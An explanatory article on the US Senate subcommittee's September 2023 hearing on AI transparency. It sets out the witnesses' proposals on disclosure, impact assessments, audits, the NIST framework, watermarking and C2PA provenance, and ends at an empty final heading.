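# The US Senate's September 2023 Hearing on Transparency in Artificial Intelligence

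## The hearing and its participants

On 12 September 2023, a US Senate subcommittee held a two-hour hearing on what the public should know about artificial intelligence. The witnesses were two officers of technology trade associations, a university dean and the director of a human rights group. Senators asked them about two different problems that are both called transparency. The first was what companies should have to disclose about the AI systems they build and use. The second was how someone looking at a picture, or listening to a voice on the phone, can find out whether a machine made it. The printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains the oral and written testimony, statements from outsiders, and the witnesses' answers to questions senators sent them afterwards.

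The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security is part of the Senate's Commerce Committee. In 2023 it had eight Democrats and seven Republicans. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, chaired it, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was its ranking member, meaning its senior minority-party member. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the full committee, also attended and asked the most questions.

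### What a subcommittee hearing can do

Committees use hearings to collect information. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings, and notes that the types overlap. The September 2023 hearing came closest to the legislative type, although the senators were not considering a specific bill. Committees may hold legislative hearings before anyone has introduced a bill, to gather material for one.

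No rule requires a committee to draft or vote on a bill after a hearing. The Subcommittee could not make a company disclose anything that afternoon, and the two trade associations did not commit their member companies to anything by testifying. The hearing was useful mostly because it recorded positions that senators and lobbyists could later hold each other to. Senators had until 26 September to submit written questions, and Hickenlooper asked the witnesses to answer by 10 October.

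The Subcommittee's jurisdiction explains why the senators spoke so much about consumers. When it was called the Subcommittee on Manufacturing, Trade, and Consumer Protection, it covered consumer protection, product safety, and data privacy and security, among other subjects. It also oversaw the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

Another agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), came up more often at the hearing. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and writes technical standards and guidance. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice. In January 2023 it had published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. FedScoop reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the framework the "gold standard". Much of the afternoon's disagreement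 was about whether a voluntary guide is enough.

### A crowded week

ChatGPT, which made generative AI familiar to the public, had been released less than ten months before the hearing, in November 2022. Blackburn recalled the reaction as "Wait a minute, what is this?" In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House that included a system for marking AI-generated content. The European Union expected to finish its AI Act by the end of the year, and several people at the hearing worried that other governments would set the rules before Congress had written any.

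Blackburn called the week of the hearing "AI Week on the Hill". On the same afternoon as the Commerce hearing, a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee held its own, subtitled "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). The next day senators were due at the first AI Insight Forum, part of a series of meetings on AI that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had organised. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, who sat on both Commerce and Judiciary, questioned the Commerce witnesses by video. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico admitted that he had a hard time keeping up with the subject and hoped the forum would help a little.

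### The two letters

Hickenlooper opened by citing two letters he had signed, each about one of the two problems discussed at the hearing.

The first was an April 2023 letter about AI systems from Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn to the heads of six business associations: BSA, the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet, the Business Roundtable, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, though Hickenlooper described it at the hearing as a letter to tech companies. The senators asked how the associations' member companies planned to build safe and transparent AI, how the AI RMF fitted with what those companies already did, what more NIST could do to help, and how best to help consumers understand and trust the AI in the products they buy.

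TechNet (2023) replied in May on behalf of its members, and the Information Technology Industry Council replied on 1 June. Hickenlooper told the hearing that the responses showed the framework helping companies "build accountability, transparency, and fairness into their products". That reading is generous, because the senators had asked lobbying organisations to describe their own members' good practice and had not asked for evidence that an outsider could check. Such replies can show that large firms like the framework, but not whether it has made any product safer.

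The second letter carried the date of the hearing itself, and it was about content. In it Hickenlooper and Thune (2023) wrote to Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. John Thune was a Republican from South Dakota who sat on the full committee. The senators wanted to know:

- what federal research was under way on certifying the origin of AI-generated works, and whether it would involve academia, civil society and business;
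- how to stop people from removing, altering or counterfeiting a watermark (a mark in content that signals where it came from);
- how the techniques would differ between audio, video, text and images;
- whether different sectors, such as education and digital media, would need different systems;
- how the office was working with other agencies to educate consumers.

These are good questions, and the second and third are technically hard. Senator Hickenlooper's office announced the letter in *Hickenlooper, Thune Urge Federal Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which noted that the country had no comprehensive federal standards for identifying AI-generated content. The senators did, however, have a finished federal document on AI systems to debate.

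### The four witnesses

Victoria Espinel was chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents makers of business software, including Adobe, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday. Espinel had testified to the same committee about AI in December 2017, and she now told it "Do not wait." She wanted a law confined to high-risk uses of AI, meaning those that help decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, a home or health care. Companies that develop or use AI systems for these purposes would have to manage the risks, assess the systems' impact every year and certify publicly that they had done so.

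Ramayya Krishnan was dean of Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College, a school for information systems and public policy, and did not represent an industry body. He probably asked for more legal requirements than the other three witnesses. He proposed audited documentation of training data, an independent test report for any AI system in a high-stakes use, and compulsory labels on all output from generative models. He also accused the leading vendors, without naming them, of being unwilling to disclose what data they had used and how they had trained their models to avoid harmful answers.

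Sam Gregory directed WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has spent three decades helping people make trustworthy video of abuses and other events. Since 2018 it has also worked on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Gregory wanted a standard way to show how AI was used in a piece of media. He insisted that it should not reveal who made the media, and that nobody should have to use it for ordinary footage.

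Rob Strayer led policy at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a broader association than BSA whose members included makers of hardware, semiconductors and network equipment as well as software and internet companies. He had earlier been responsible for cyber policy at the State Department. Strayer favoured transparency as a way to win public trust, but he wanted Congress to identify which harms existing law did not cover before it wrote new legislation.

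Some press coverage omitted Strayer's position. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Should Mandate AI Guidelines for Transparency and Labeling, Say Witnesses* (2023), the experts told senators that the country should pass a law mandating transparency. Fischler (2023), reporting for States Newsroom, likewise wrote that the witnesses called for comprehensive standards. These accounts are accurate for Espinel and Krishnan and partly accurate for Gregory, but Strayer's written statement supports new legislation only where a specific harm exists and current law is insufficient or absent. Espinel's and Strayer's trade associations therefore gave different advice, although their members are in much the same business.

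Espinel and Krishnan also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel Congress created to advise the administration. Both said they were not speaking for it. Late in the hearing, Cantwell asked whether the panel had reached any conclusion on handling deepfakes internationally, given that different agencies deal with consumer fraud and national security. Espinel, who chaired the panel's international working group, replied that "the short answer is no" and that rules restricted what she could say in public. Cantwell pointed out that her committee had created the panel and given it a few years to think.

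### What the senators wanted

Hickenlooper focused on consumer trust. He compared AI to the first car and the first personal computer, which brought buyers both benefits and risks, and said that Congress should set "reasonable rules of the road". He saw transparency as a way to let Americans understand what AI can and cannot do, and so trust it.

Blackburn agreed on trust but had other priorities. She had worked for a decade on a national data privacy law, and she said such a law should be "a first step" because people cannot protect themselves from AI systems without control over the data those systems use. She thought the public debate had focused too much on doomsday and too little on benefits in fields such as medicine and finance. She also warned that China was not slowing down and that American rules must not give it an advantage. Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, found it "annoying"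 that the Senate had taken up AI before finishing its work on privacy.

Cantwell described the hearing's two concrete cases of deception. In the first, a scammer used AI to imitate the daughter of a family in Pierce County, in Cantwell's home state. The caller said she had crashed her car and that a man would hurt her unless the family wired $10,000. The second was a fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon, which caused a dip in the stock market. Cantwell gave no date or figure for the dip, and the two cases don't show how common such deceptions were. Both times, people had little time to detect the fake. The family had to judge the voice during the call, and traders reacted before anyone had corrected the picture.

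Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, arrived later and offered a litmus test to apply before any proposal: "Does existing law address whatever potential vulnerability we are concerned about?" After talking with experts, he had concluded that existing law would cover the vast majority of concerns and that Congress should address only the rest.

Young's test is close to Strayer's advice and is a sensible place to begin, but its result depends on what "address" means. On one reading, existing law already covers the Pierce County call and Congress need not act, because demanding money by threats and deceit was a crime long before voice cloning. But punishing the caller, if the police ever find him, does not help the parents tell a false voice from a real one. Most transparency proposals are meant to help people before the harm occurs. Young also pointed out that applying old statutes to new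 technology takes people who understand both, and he thought the government needed many more of them. Krishnan agreed and suggested scholarships for students who would then work in public service.

### Who was not there

No company that develops AI had its own witness at the hearing. Microsoft was a member of BSA, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was testifying that day at the Judiciary hearing, alongside the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were not on the list of BSA members that Espinel gave the Subcommittee. So when Krishnan accused the leading vendors of secrecy about their training data, no witness could say what a particular company withheld, or why.

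The panel also included no one from a bank, hospital or employer that uses AI to make decisions about people, and no one who had been subject to such a decision. NIST sent no witness, although Espinel, Krishnan and Strayer all discussed its framework. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the full committee, did not attend but submitted a statement opposing new regulation. The outside statements in the appendix came from the R Street Institute, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Cato Institute, all Washington think tanks.

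### Two kinds of transparency

The witnesses moved so freely between the hearing's two problems that a listener could have mistaken them for one. When asked how companies make AI transparent, Espinel gave the examples of telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and when an image is AI-generated or has been altered. She then discussed impact assessments, which are a different kind of measure.

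Krishnan's written statement distinguishes most clearly between two kinds of transparency. He used "content transparency" for the labelling and detection of AI-generated text, images, audio and video. He separately discussed transparency in the "AI pipeline", meaning the training data, the models built from it and the applications built on those models. Strayer defined transparency as being clear about how an AI system "is built, operates, and functions", which fits only the pipeline. Gregory spoke mostly about content transparency.

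The two differ in who needs the information and who can supply it. A person denied a bank loan wants to know whether software played a part in the decision, what data it learned from and whether anyone checked it for bias. The bank and its software supplier are identifiable businesses with records that a law can require them to produce. The family in Pierce County had no dealings with the maker of the voice-cloning tool and did not know which tool it was. They needed to know whether the voice on the phone was cloned, and the scammer was the only person on the call who could have told them.

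The two kinds also share vocabulary, as in Krishnan's testimony, where "provenance" sometimes means where a developer got its training data and sometimes where a picture came from. A notice that one is talking to a chatbot is hard to classify because it works like a label but discloses something about a system. Strayer treated it as a system disclosure, for which the company offering the chatbot to the public would be responsible.

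## Disclosure about AI systems and whether to require it

A company can disclose many things about an AI system, from the fact that it uses one to the results of outside tests. The witnesses discussed five kinds of disclosure, often together, although each has different readers.

| Disclosure | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that a person is dealing with an AI system, or that one played a part in a decision | Customers and applicants |
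| Model card | A fact sheet on a model's features, limitations, intended uses and data sources | Companies that buy or build on the model, and some consumers |
| Training-data documentation | Where the data came from, the developer's right to use it, and checks for bias | Auditors, copyright owners, deployers |
| Impact assessment | The system's purpose, the harms it could cause and the steps taken against them | The company's own managers and engineers |
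| Independent validation report | An outsider's test of how well the system performs in a particular use | Deployers and regulators |

Companies were already producing model cards voluntarily in 2023, and Strayer called them "pretty fulsome explanations". But Krishnan said in a written answer to Luján that the cards made only high-level statements about data and followed no standard template with enough detail. He wanted a separate document on training data, which an outside auditor would check like a company's accounts. His comparison of this document to a nutrition label is a little misleading, because food labels are for shoppers, and few borrowers or patients could do much with an inventory of training data.

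Impact assessments would disclose little to the public, which would see only a certification that the company had done the work. Their main effect would be to make companies look for problems. Espinel explained in written answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's record that a company's own staff carry out the assessments, so they can consider information the company could not show outsiders without revealing trade secrets or private data.

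Krishnan's validation report would come from outside the company. He compared it to the work of an underwriters' laboratory, which tests whether products are safe. NIST would write standards for each high-stakes field, such as health care or recruiting, and an auditor would test the system against those standards before anyone put it to use.

### What a loan applicant would learn

Espinel wanted the law to give developers and deployers separate duties because they know different things. Her example of a deployer was a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The software company that built the system can describe the training data, but it usually cannot see what happens after the sale. The bank knows how it uses the system, whether a loan officer reviews the results, what customers have complained about, and whether its lending has put part of the community at a disadvantage.

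Suppose the bank turns an applicant down. What she learns depends on which proposal is in force:

- A notice would tell her that software played a significant part in the decision. Strayer thought the deployer should provide this, with a plain account of how the system works and its known limits, and that the developer's terms of sale should not forbid it.
- A model card would tell her what the system is for and where it performs badly, if the bank passed the card on.
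- Training-data documentation would tell her, or more likely an expert helping her, where the system's data came from and how the developer had checked it for bias.
- Espinel's certification would tell her that the developer and the bank had assessed the risks. She would not see either assessment.
- A validation report would tell her how accurate the system was in tests, if someone published it. Krishnan did not say whether the reports would be public.

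None of these would tell her why the bank refused her, but an older law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the lender's reasons. That is a point in favour of Strayer's advice to look at existing law first. Still, an applicant can't tell from the reasons in her own case whether the system treats people like her worse than others. That requires comparing a large number of applications.

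Espinel's written statement describes an algorithm that hospitals relied on to identify patients in need of urgent care. It used past health care costs as a proxy for future need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs were lower, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than similarly sick white patients. No patient could have discovered this from her own score or from a notice that the hospital used AI. Researchers found the problem by studying the system's results across patients, and for this kind of harm, outside testing is far more useful than a notice.

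### A voluntary framework that everyone could accept

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing covers the whole organisation, and the other three functions can apply to a particular system. A bank following the framework for its loan software would decide who is responsible for the system and who can stop it (govern). It would write down what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong (map). It would test for those problems, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of applicants (measure), and then decide which ones to fix and whether to keep using the system (manage).

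The framework also lists qualities of a trustworthy system, including reliability, security, privacy, explainability and fairness. These can conflict, and Espinel pointed out that techniques for protecting privacy may make a system less accurate, which can affect fairness. The framework leaves such choices to the organisation and has no pass mark, so two banks could both follow it and tolerate very different error rates.

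The framework sets no thresholds and binds nobody, which made it easy to agree on and is probably a large part of why it became the common reference point. It probably also helped that Congress had ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and that NIST had held three workshops and taken public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. ITI's members had helped to develop it. Espinel, Krishnan and Strayer all praised the framework, though they wanted different things from Congress. Thierer (2023), a fellow at the R Street Institute who opposed compulsory audits, praised it too.

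Speakers agreed most about the government's own use of AI. Krishnan wanted Congress to make every federal agency apply the framework when it designs, buys or runs AI systems. Moran had written a similar amendment to the annual defence bill. Espinel supported using the framework in procurement, and Strayer's association had encouraged the administration to explore adding it to federal contracts. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework was a precedent, as it is voluntary for companies but has been mandatory for federal agencies since 2017.

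Krishnan also thought "profiles" could make the framework stricter by adapting it to particular uses and possibly setting acceptable levels of risk. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Both offer practices for organisations to consider.

The framework remains voluntary in 2026, and OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) entry describes it as non-binding. NIST is now revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. People with very different politics trusted the 2023 text partly because NIST had drafted it in the open, but a law that simply referred to the framework would also adopt any changes a later administration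 made. The instruction, as NIST summarises it, does not mention the framework's aim of managing harmful bias, the part that matters most to the loan applicant.

### How much the law should require

Espinel thought good practice documents, including BSA's own, were no longer enough. BSA had been calling for compulsory impact assessments since 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Her list of high-risk uses included education, insurance and access to public places, as well as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies would have no new duties for a program that reminds people to attach a file to an email. She argued that customers would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, and that the United States had little time left to influence other countries' rules. BSA's members had a commercial interest in both faster adoption and American influence on foreign rules. Many of them already ran extensive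 risk programmes, so the law would probably cost them less than it would cost competitors starting from nothing.

Krishnan went further by proposing audits and validation reports, and in a written answer to Senator Peter Welch of Vermont he also supported a new federal commission. The commission would coordinate standards and deal with foreign governments, while existing agencies would continue to oversee AI in their own fields, such as hiring or lending. Espinel and Strayer preferred to rely on existing agencies.

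Krishnan's other institutional proposal was an AI incident response team. Documents written before a system's release cannot cover failures discovered later. Computer security had faced the same problem in 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet and the government set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in response. An AI version would catalogue failures, test models, and pass fixes and good practice to developers and users. It would cover commercial, government and military systems, and handle classified work where necessary. He thought Congress could set it up quickly within existing federally funded research centres.

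He did not think that testing by companies before release could replace such a team. In his view, much "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, had shrunk to finding prompts that trick a chatbot. That is a poor way to find reliability errors or detect whether an attacker has tampered with the training data. Nobody at the hearing objected to the response team, but Krishnan left open whether companies would have to report their failures to it. Since 2023, NIST has added guidance and a resource centre to its framework, but not a team of this kind.

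Strayer's written statement names existing laws he wanted the government to check for gaps, including copyright law for training data, the Federal Trade Commission Act for deception, product liability for physical injury, and the Civil Rights Act for discrimination. He also wanted policymakers to look first at international standards, including one on AI management systems that was then in preparation. Without agreed ways to measure a model's risks, he said, regulators could not apply their rules effectively. The audits Krishnan proposed also depended on standards that NIST had not yet written. Krishnan wanted Congress to order the standards and require the reports, while Strayer wanted to wait to see whether a law was needed.

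Those who favoured relying on existing law disagreed about what it allows. Thierer counted on agencies to use their powers over unfair and deceptive practices. Cruz, who also wanted to enforce current law before adding to it, called the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority". A review of gaps in the law will find many more if agencies cannot use their general powers against AI companies.

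Strayer warned repeatedly against forcing companies to reveal source code, which could expose trade secrets and help attackers manipulate a system. No other witness had asked for source code. He seems to have had Europe in mind, since in his answers to Cruz he objected to European rules that would give market surveillance authorities access to it. Training data is a harder case because Krishnan did want it documented, and its make-up can be commercially sensitive. An auditor could address part of this concern by checking confidential records without publishing them.

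Strayer did not share the agreement on binding rules that Broadband Breakfast reported. He thought companies should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but he did not ask Congress to require it. He came closest in a garbled reply to Blackburn about privacy law and AI regulation, saying that "both have to be done". He was much more guarded in his written statement, where he also recalled that ITI had objected to the impact assessments in a 2022 privacy bill as premature and too broad, even though he told Welch that ITI's members carry out such assessments themselves.

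### Objections to assessments, audits and notices

Cruz compared mandatory impact assessments to reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. By his figures, these reviews average over 600 pages and take 4.5 years, and some have taken more than 17 years. He asked Espinel in writing for concrete evidence that AI assessments would be cheaper and faster for large, medium and small businesses. She answered that a law could limit a developer's assessment to the system's intended use, its known limitations, the specific high risks and what the company had done about them, the type of training data, and a summary of testing. She added that a company could build one process to satisfy several states' privacy laws.

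Espinel's answer about length was reasonable, but she gave no costs for firms of any size. When Cruz asked which of her members supported the requirement, she referred him to BSA's membership list. Cruz also asked Strayer how small businesses were reacting to proposed rules. Strayer replied that overly broad regulation would especially hurt them, but he gave no examples.

The comparison with environmental reviews is still weaker than its numbers make it look. Those reviews are slow partly because a project cannot go ahead until the agency finishes, and because opponents can challenge the result in court. Under Espinel's plan, the company would write its own assessment, and she did not propose that a regulator approve it. This removes a major cause of delay, but it also means no outsider would notice a careless assessment. Cruz argued more convincingly that the wide use of impact assessments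 does not make them good policy. Espinel could point to many laws that require them, but she cited no evidence of how much harm they had prevented.

Thierer attacked audits more directly. He wrote that an accountant can check whether figures add up, but no metric gives the correct amount of privacy, safety or security in an algorithm. Some systems change weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished. He also argued that formal audits would give opponents of AI several chances to block it, and could let politicians meddle with platforms that carry speech.

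Thierer's point about metrics is right about setting thresholds but less convincing about measurement. An auditor can measure how often a lending system wrongly predicts that people will default, and whether it does so more often for one group, without deciding how many mistakes are acceptable. Congress or a regulator would have to decide that. Thierer wanted policy to focus on how systems perform, and a validation report is one way to find that out. His objection about speed is harder to answer. Krishnan called for continuous monitoring standards but did not say how large a change to a system should trigger a new audit. Cruz's only written question to Krishnan was about detecting AI-generated images, so Krishnan did not have to defend his audit proposal in writing.

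Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute observed that most definitions of AI would cover search engines, spellcheckers and voice assistants. If nearly every product carried the same AI warning, consumers would tire of it and learn nothing. This is a strong argument against requiring notices on everything, but a weaker one against Strayer's narrower principle that companies should disclose an AI system when it interacts directly with a user or plays a significant role in a decision. A borrower who is refused a loan, for example, is unlikely to be tired of notices that software contributed to the decision. Huddleston also thought that government should not design user interfaces. The witnesses held similar views, and Krishnan and Strayer both said that the best form of notice depends on the context.

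Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned the Senate Commerce Committee that transparency can make some systems less accurate. She meant explainability, a system's ability to give the reasons for a result. A simple set of rules is easy to explain but may predict poorly, while a neural network may predict well but offer no explanation. Omaar acknowledged, quoting a 2022 paper, that no systematic study had established how often this trade-off occurs, and she asked Congress to fund research on it. The trade-off would matter a great deal if Congress required every system to explain its decisions. It matters less to the witnesses' main proposals, because a company can document its training data or submit to an outside test without changing the model.

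Omaar also argued that the law should hold AI to the same standard as people, whose decisions are not always transparent either. This is partly fair, but one lending system can repeat the same error at every branch of a bank. Cantwell feared that machine learning could build a kind of "online redlining" into a system, where it might go unnoticed for years. Omaar left lending and employment aside because she considered them outside the Subcommittee's scope, although much of the hearing dealt with examples from those areas.

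### Risks or rights

Espinel, Krishnan and Strayer wanted legal duties to depend on how risky a system's use is. Gregory thought this approach would leave gaps if Congress relied on it alone. High-risk uses are hard to define because the risk depends on the context and on who is affected, and a risk-based law leaves much of the judgement to companies. An image generator does not decide whether anyone gets a job or a loan, so it would fall outside Espinel's list, but people use such tools to make sexual images of women without their consent.

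Gregory wanted the law to start from constitutional and human rights and protect them by default. Welch asked him whether platforms should let users opt out of having their data collected to train AI. Gregory replied that it would be better to collect the data only from users who opted in. Under a purely risk-based law, someone would first have to show that the training was risky enough to regulate.

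His criticism of fixed lists is persuasive, but he did not explain how a company would determine which rights its product affected or who would settle disputes. By contrast, a bank can see immediately from Espinel's list that its loan software is on it.

The disagreement matters most in practice for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Gregory wanted compulsory documentation for these models, testing before release, outside audits, and human rights impact assessments before and after release. In his answers to Cruz about Europe's AI Act, Strayer said the Act's requirements should apply to a foundation model only when someone puts it to a high-risk use.

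## Labels, watermarks and provenance for AI-generated content

Gregory complained that people used "watermarking" for three different things. It could mean a visible label, such as the words "Made with AI" on a picture, or a hidden signal in a file's pixels or sound, or in a model's training data. It could also mean a signed record of how someone made and edited a file, which does not work like a watermark on paper. The confusion matters for legislation because each gives different information and fails for different reasons.

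### Labels, hidden signals and signed records

Anyone can read a visible label without special software, and Gregory thought labels might suit election advertisements. But labels are also the easiest marks to lose, because people can crop them out, cover them, or use specialised tools to remove them without a trace. Someone can also remove a label unintentionally by cutting a clip from a long video that showed it only at the start. Even an intact label gives little detail, since "Made with AI" could describe a fabricated image of a riot or a real photograph with a retouched sky.

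To add a hidden watermark, a program typically encodes a string of ones and zeros as changes across an image that are too small for people to notice, and a matching detector later reads the string back. Editing damages some of the bits, so the detector counts how many match. With a 100-bit mark, an unmarked picture would match about 50 bits by chance, and a detector that accepts one false alarm in 10,000 pictures would need at least 69 matches. A positive result is good evidence that a particular company's tool made the picture, but a negative result is very weak evidence that the picture isn't AI-generated, because it may come from a tool that adds a different mark or none.

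Gregory also included marks in training data, which could record that an artist did not want models trained on the work. But many datasets already in use lacked such marks. He doubted that small companies and open-source projects could maintain reliable hidden watermarks. If they could not, a badly designed standard would strengthen the few large AI companies.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has an open standard, also called C2PA, for signed records of how a file was made and edited. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records what it did, computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can check the signature, and the fingerprint no longer matches if the file has since been altered. The next program that follows the standard adds its own signed entry. The resulting history, known as Content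 Credentials, can include the camera model, the editing software and the AI system involved, according to The Washington Post.

A C2PA record can describe a mixture of filming, ordinary editing and AI, which a label or hidden watermark can't do in any detail. But the record is metadata stored alongside the picture, so it is lost in a screenshot and may be lost when a platform makes its own copy of an upload. The standard lets software reconnect a copy with its lost record if someone runs the search.

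None of these marks proves that content is true. Gregory compared a citizen journalist who cannot safely use provenance tools with a foreign state television channel that uses them on everything. The channel's files could have flawless provenance records even if its reporting was unreliable. A sign that AI was used doesn't make content false either, and Gregory pointed out that most people who make synthetic media mean no harm.

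### Content without a mark

When content carries no mark, an analyst or a program can look for traces that AI generators leave. Gregory advised against the popular tip of looking for distorted hands or a face that never blinks, because developers soon fix such faults. People are also poor at spotting fakes, and one study he cited found that listeners recognised cloned speech only 73% of the time.

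In 2023, detection software often failed on content from unfamiliar generators, and an expert frequently had to interpret the results. Protecting someone against voice cloning could mean adapting the software to that person's voice. Cruz asked Krishnan in writing how often the best tools wrongly identify authentic images as AI-generated. Krishnan answered with his case for labels and a list of research papers but gave no figure.

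The harm from a detector's false alarms grows with the amount of real footage it checks. If a detector wrongly flagged one real video in a hundred, a platform that checked a million real videos would mark 10,000 of them as fake.

### A real video with a cloned voice

In a written answer in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Gregory mentioned a phone video with synthetic sound in only part of it. A bystander could film a mayor's speech, somebody else could replace one sentence with a cloned voice, and another user could repost the result without its metadata.

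A "Made with AI" label would appear only if the forger or the editing app added one. Even then, it would be somewhat misleading, since the mayor, the crowd and most of the speech are real. The user who reposts the video could also crop the label out.

If the voice-cloning tool adds a hidden watermark, the replaced sentence would contain it. The watermark could survive the repost because it is part of the sound. But a viewer would need the right company's detector, and that detector would have to find a mark lasting a few seconds in compressed audio.

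C2PA would give the best account before the repost, if the phone and the editing program both supported it. The record would show that the phone captured the video and that the program then replaced part of the sound using AI. After the repost, the viewer would see none of this. A forger could also delete the record at the start, and nobody would find that suspicious as long as most phone footage has no record.

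The remaining method is detection. An image detector would correctly classify the picture as real, but a careless user might conclude that the whole video was real. An audio detector might catch the false sentence if someone thought to test the sound separately. The bystander's original file, or another person's recording of the same speech, would probably be more useful than any of these methods.

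The Pierce County family, who heard a clone of their daughter's voice on a live call, would have had even less help. An ordinary phone call has no picture to label and no file to carry a provenance record. The scammer's tool might put a hidden watermark in the voice, but the phone or the network would have to detect it and warn the parents during the call.

Klobuchar wrote to Krishnan that three seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice. He replied that audio watermarking could reduce voice-cloning fraud "as long as content labeling and detection requirements are in place". That is a demanding condition, and even if it were met, a scammer could choose a tool that adds no watermark. Detecting a clone without a watermark would require analysing poor phone audio within seconds, perhaps by comparing it with samples of the daughter's real voice. The family's best defence was to hang up and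 call her.

### What the law should require

Krishnan asked for the broadest rule. He wanted Congress to require every AI model that produces content, open source or closed, to mark its output and to come with a tool that detects the mark. He thought this would help developers as well as viewers. Developers train models on text and images from the internet, and they need to tell human work from machine output because the mix affects how well the next model performs.

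He admitted that nobody had solved the problem for text. University of Maryland researchers, whose work Gregory cited, had published one approach in 2023. Before the model picks each word, the software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into favoured and disfavoured words, and nudges the model towards the favoured ones. If half the vocabulary is favoured, an unmarked passage of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words. A marked passage might contain 140, which would almost never happen by chance. But a thorough paraphrase replaces many of the words, and a short factual answer gives the model little choice of wording, which leaves little room for a pattern.

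A law covering all content would thus have required something developers could not reliably do. When Cantwell pressed him, Krishnan limited the proposal to images and video and said that text needed research. He also became less strict about compliance. In written answers to Luján and to Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, he expected some open-source tools would always ignore the rule, and said it would be a major step forward if all the major developers adopted it voluntarily. Besides labels, he wanted an enforceable code of conduct for synthetic media, with an agency such as the Federal Election Commission enforcing it during elections.

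Gregory accepted that the law could require disclosure of AI origin in certain cases, but he opposed a blanket requirement for all audiovisual AI. He wanted provenance tools to be opt-in for footage that people film themselves, and he wanted every system to leave out personal identity unless the user chose to include it. He argued that the public needs to know how someone used AI, which does not require knowing who that person is.

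Gregory's reasons came from WITNESS's work with people who film abuses. A record that identifies someone who filmed the police, by name or through other details, can put that person in danger. He gave the example of domestic violence survivors, whom social media rules on real names had already put at risk. The C2PA standard, whose task force on threats and harms Gregory had co-chaired, does not require identity. He worried that once it was widely used, authoritarian governments could use it for surveillance. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) later agreed that labelling and provenance techniques can create privacy risks if they lack safeguards for personal data.

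Schatz asked whether AI labels should be permanent where technically feasible. Espinel replied that nobody should later remove a watermark from an authentic image. Gregory wanted people to be able to redact sensitive details. These positions are compatible if a system can hide a name and still show that someone removed it. But a law that banned any removal of provenance data would put Gregory's witnesses at risk.

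Omaar preferred provenance standards to mandatory notices, and asked the Subcommittee to fund NIST's support for the standards. She argued that a notice can defeat the purpose of a tool designed to write human-like emails or imitate a customer service agent. Her argument is reasonable for an email that a person checks and sends under their own name, but much weaker for customer service, where the company gains from the imitation and the customer may want to know. Espinel, Krishnan and Strayer all thought companies should tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

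Omaar and Gregory both supported C2PA but wanted different things from it. Omaar's example of useful metadata included a file's author, creation date and location. Those details could help a reader trust a news photograph, but they are also the details an anonymous witness most needs to hide.

### Real footage that people call fake

Gregory told Cantwell that WITNESS very frequently saw people dismiss real recordings as AI-generated, and saw others unable to prove that the recordings were real. Law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2018, meaning that someone caught on video benefits from the existence of deepfakes without making one.

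Gregory described such incidents as highly prevalent in WITNESS's casework but gave no count. People bring WITNESS recordings that are already in dispute, so its cases can't show how common the tactic is overall. They are better evidence that local journalists lack help. In March 2023 WITNESS began piloting a Deepfake Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. It took cases in Spanish, Arabic and Russian, some involving suspicious audio. Gregory said that many detection tools work less well in less widely used languages, and that the people who most need the tools often cannot get them.

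Giving everyone a detector would not be enough. Gregory had seen members of the public use unreliable tools and end up doubting real footage more. Provenance could also increase doubt. If most news organisations sign their videos, viewers may distrust an unsigned one, even when the person who filmed it had good reason to stay anonymous. Opt-in rules protect that person's privacy but cannot make viewers believe the footage. Gregory's sensible but slow remedy was to teach people that provenance is one piece of evidence among several.

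### How well the marks have worked since

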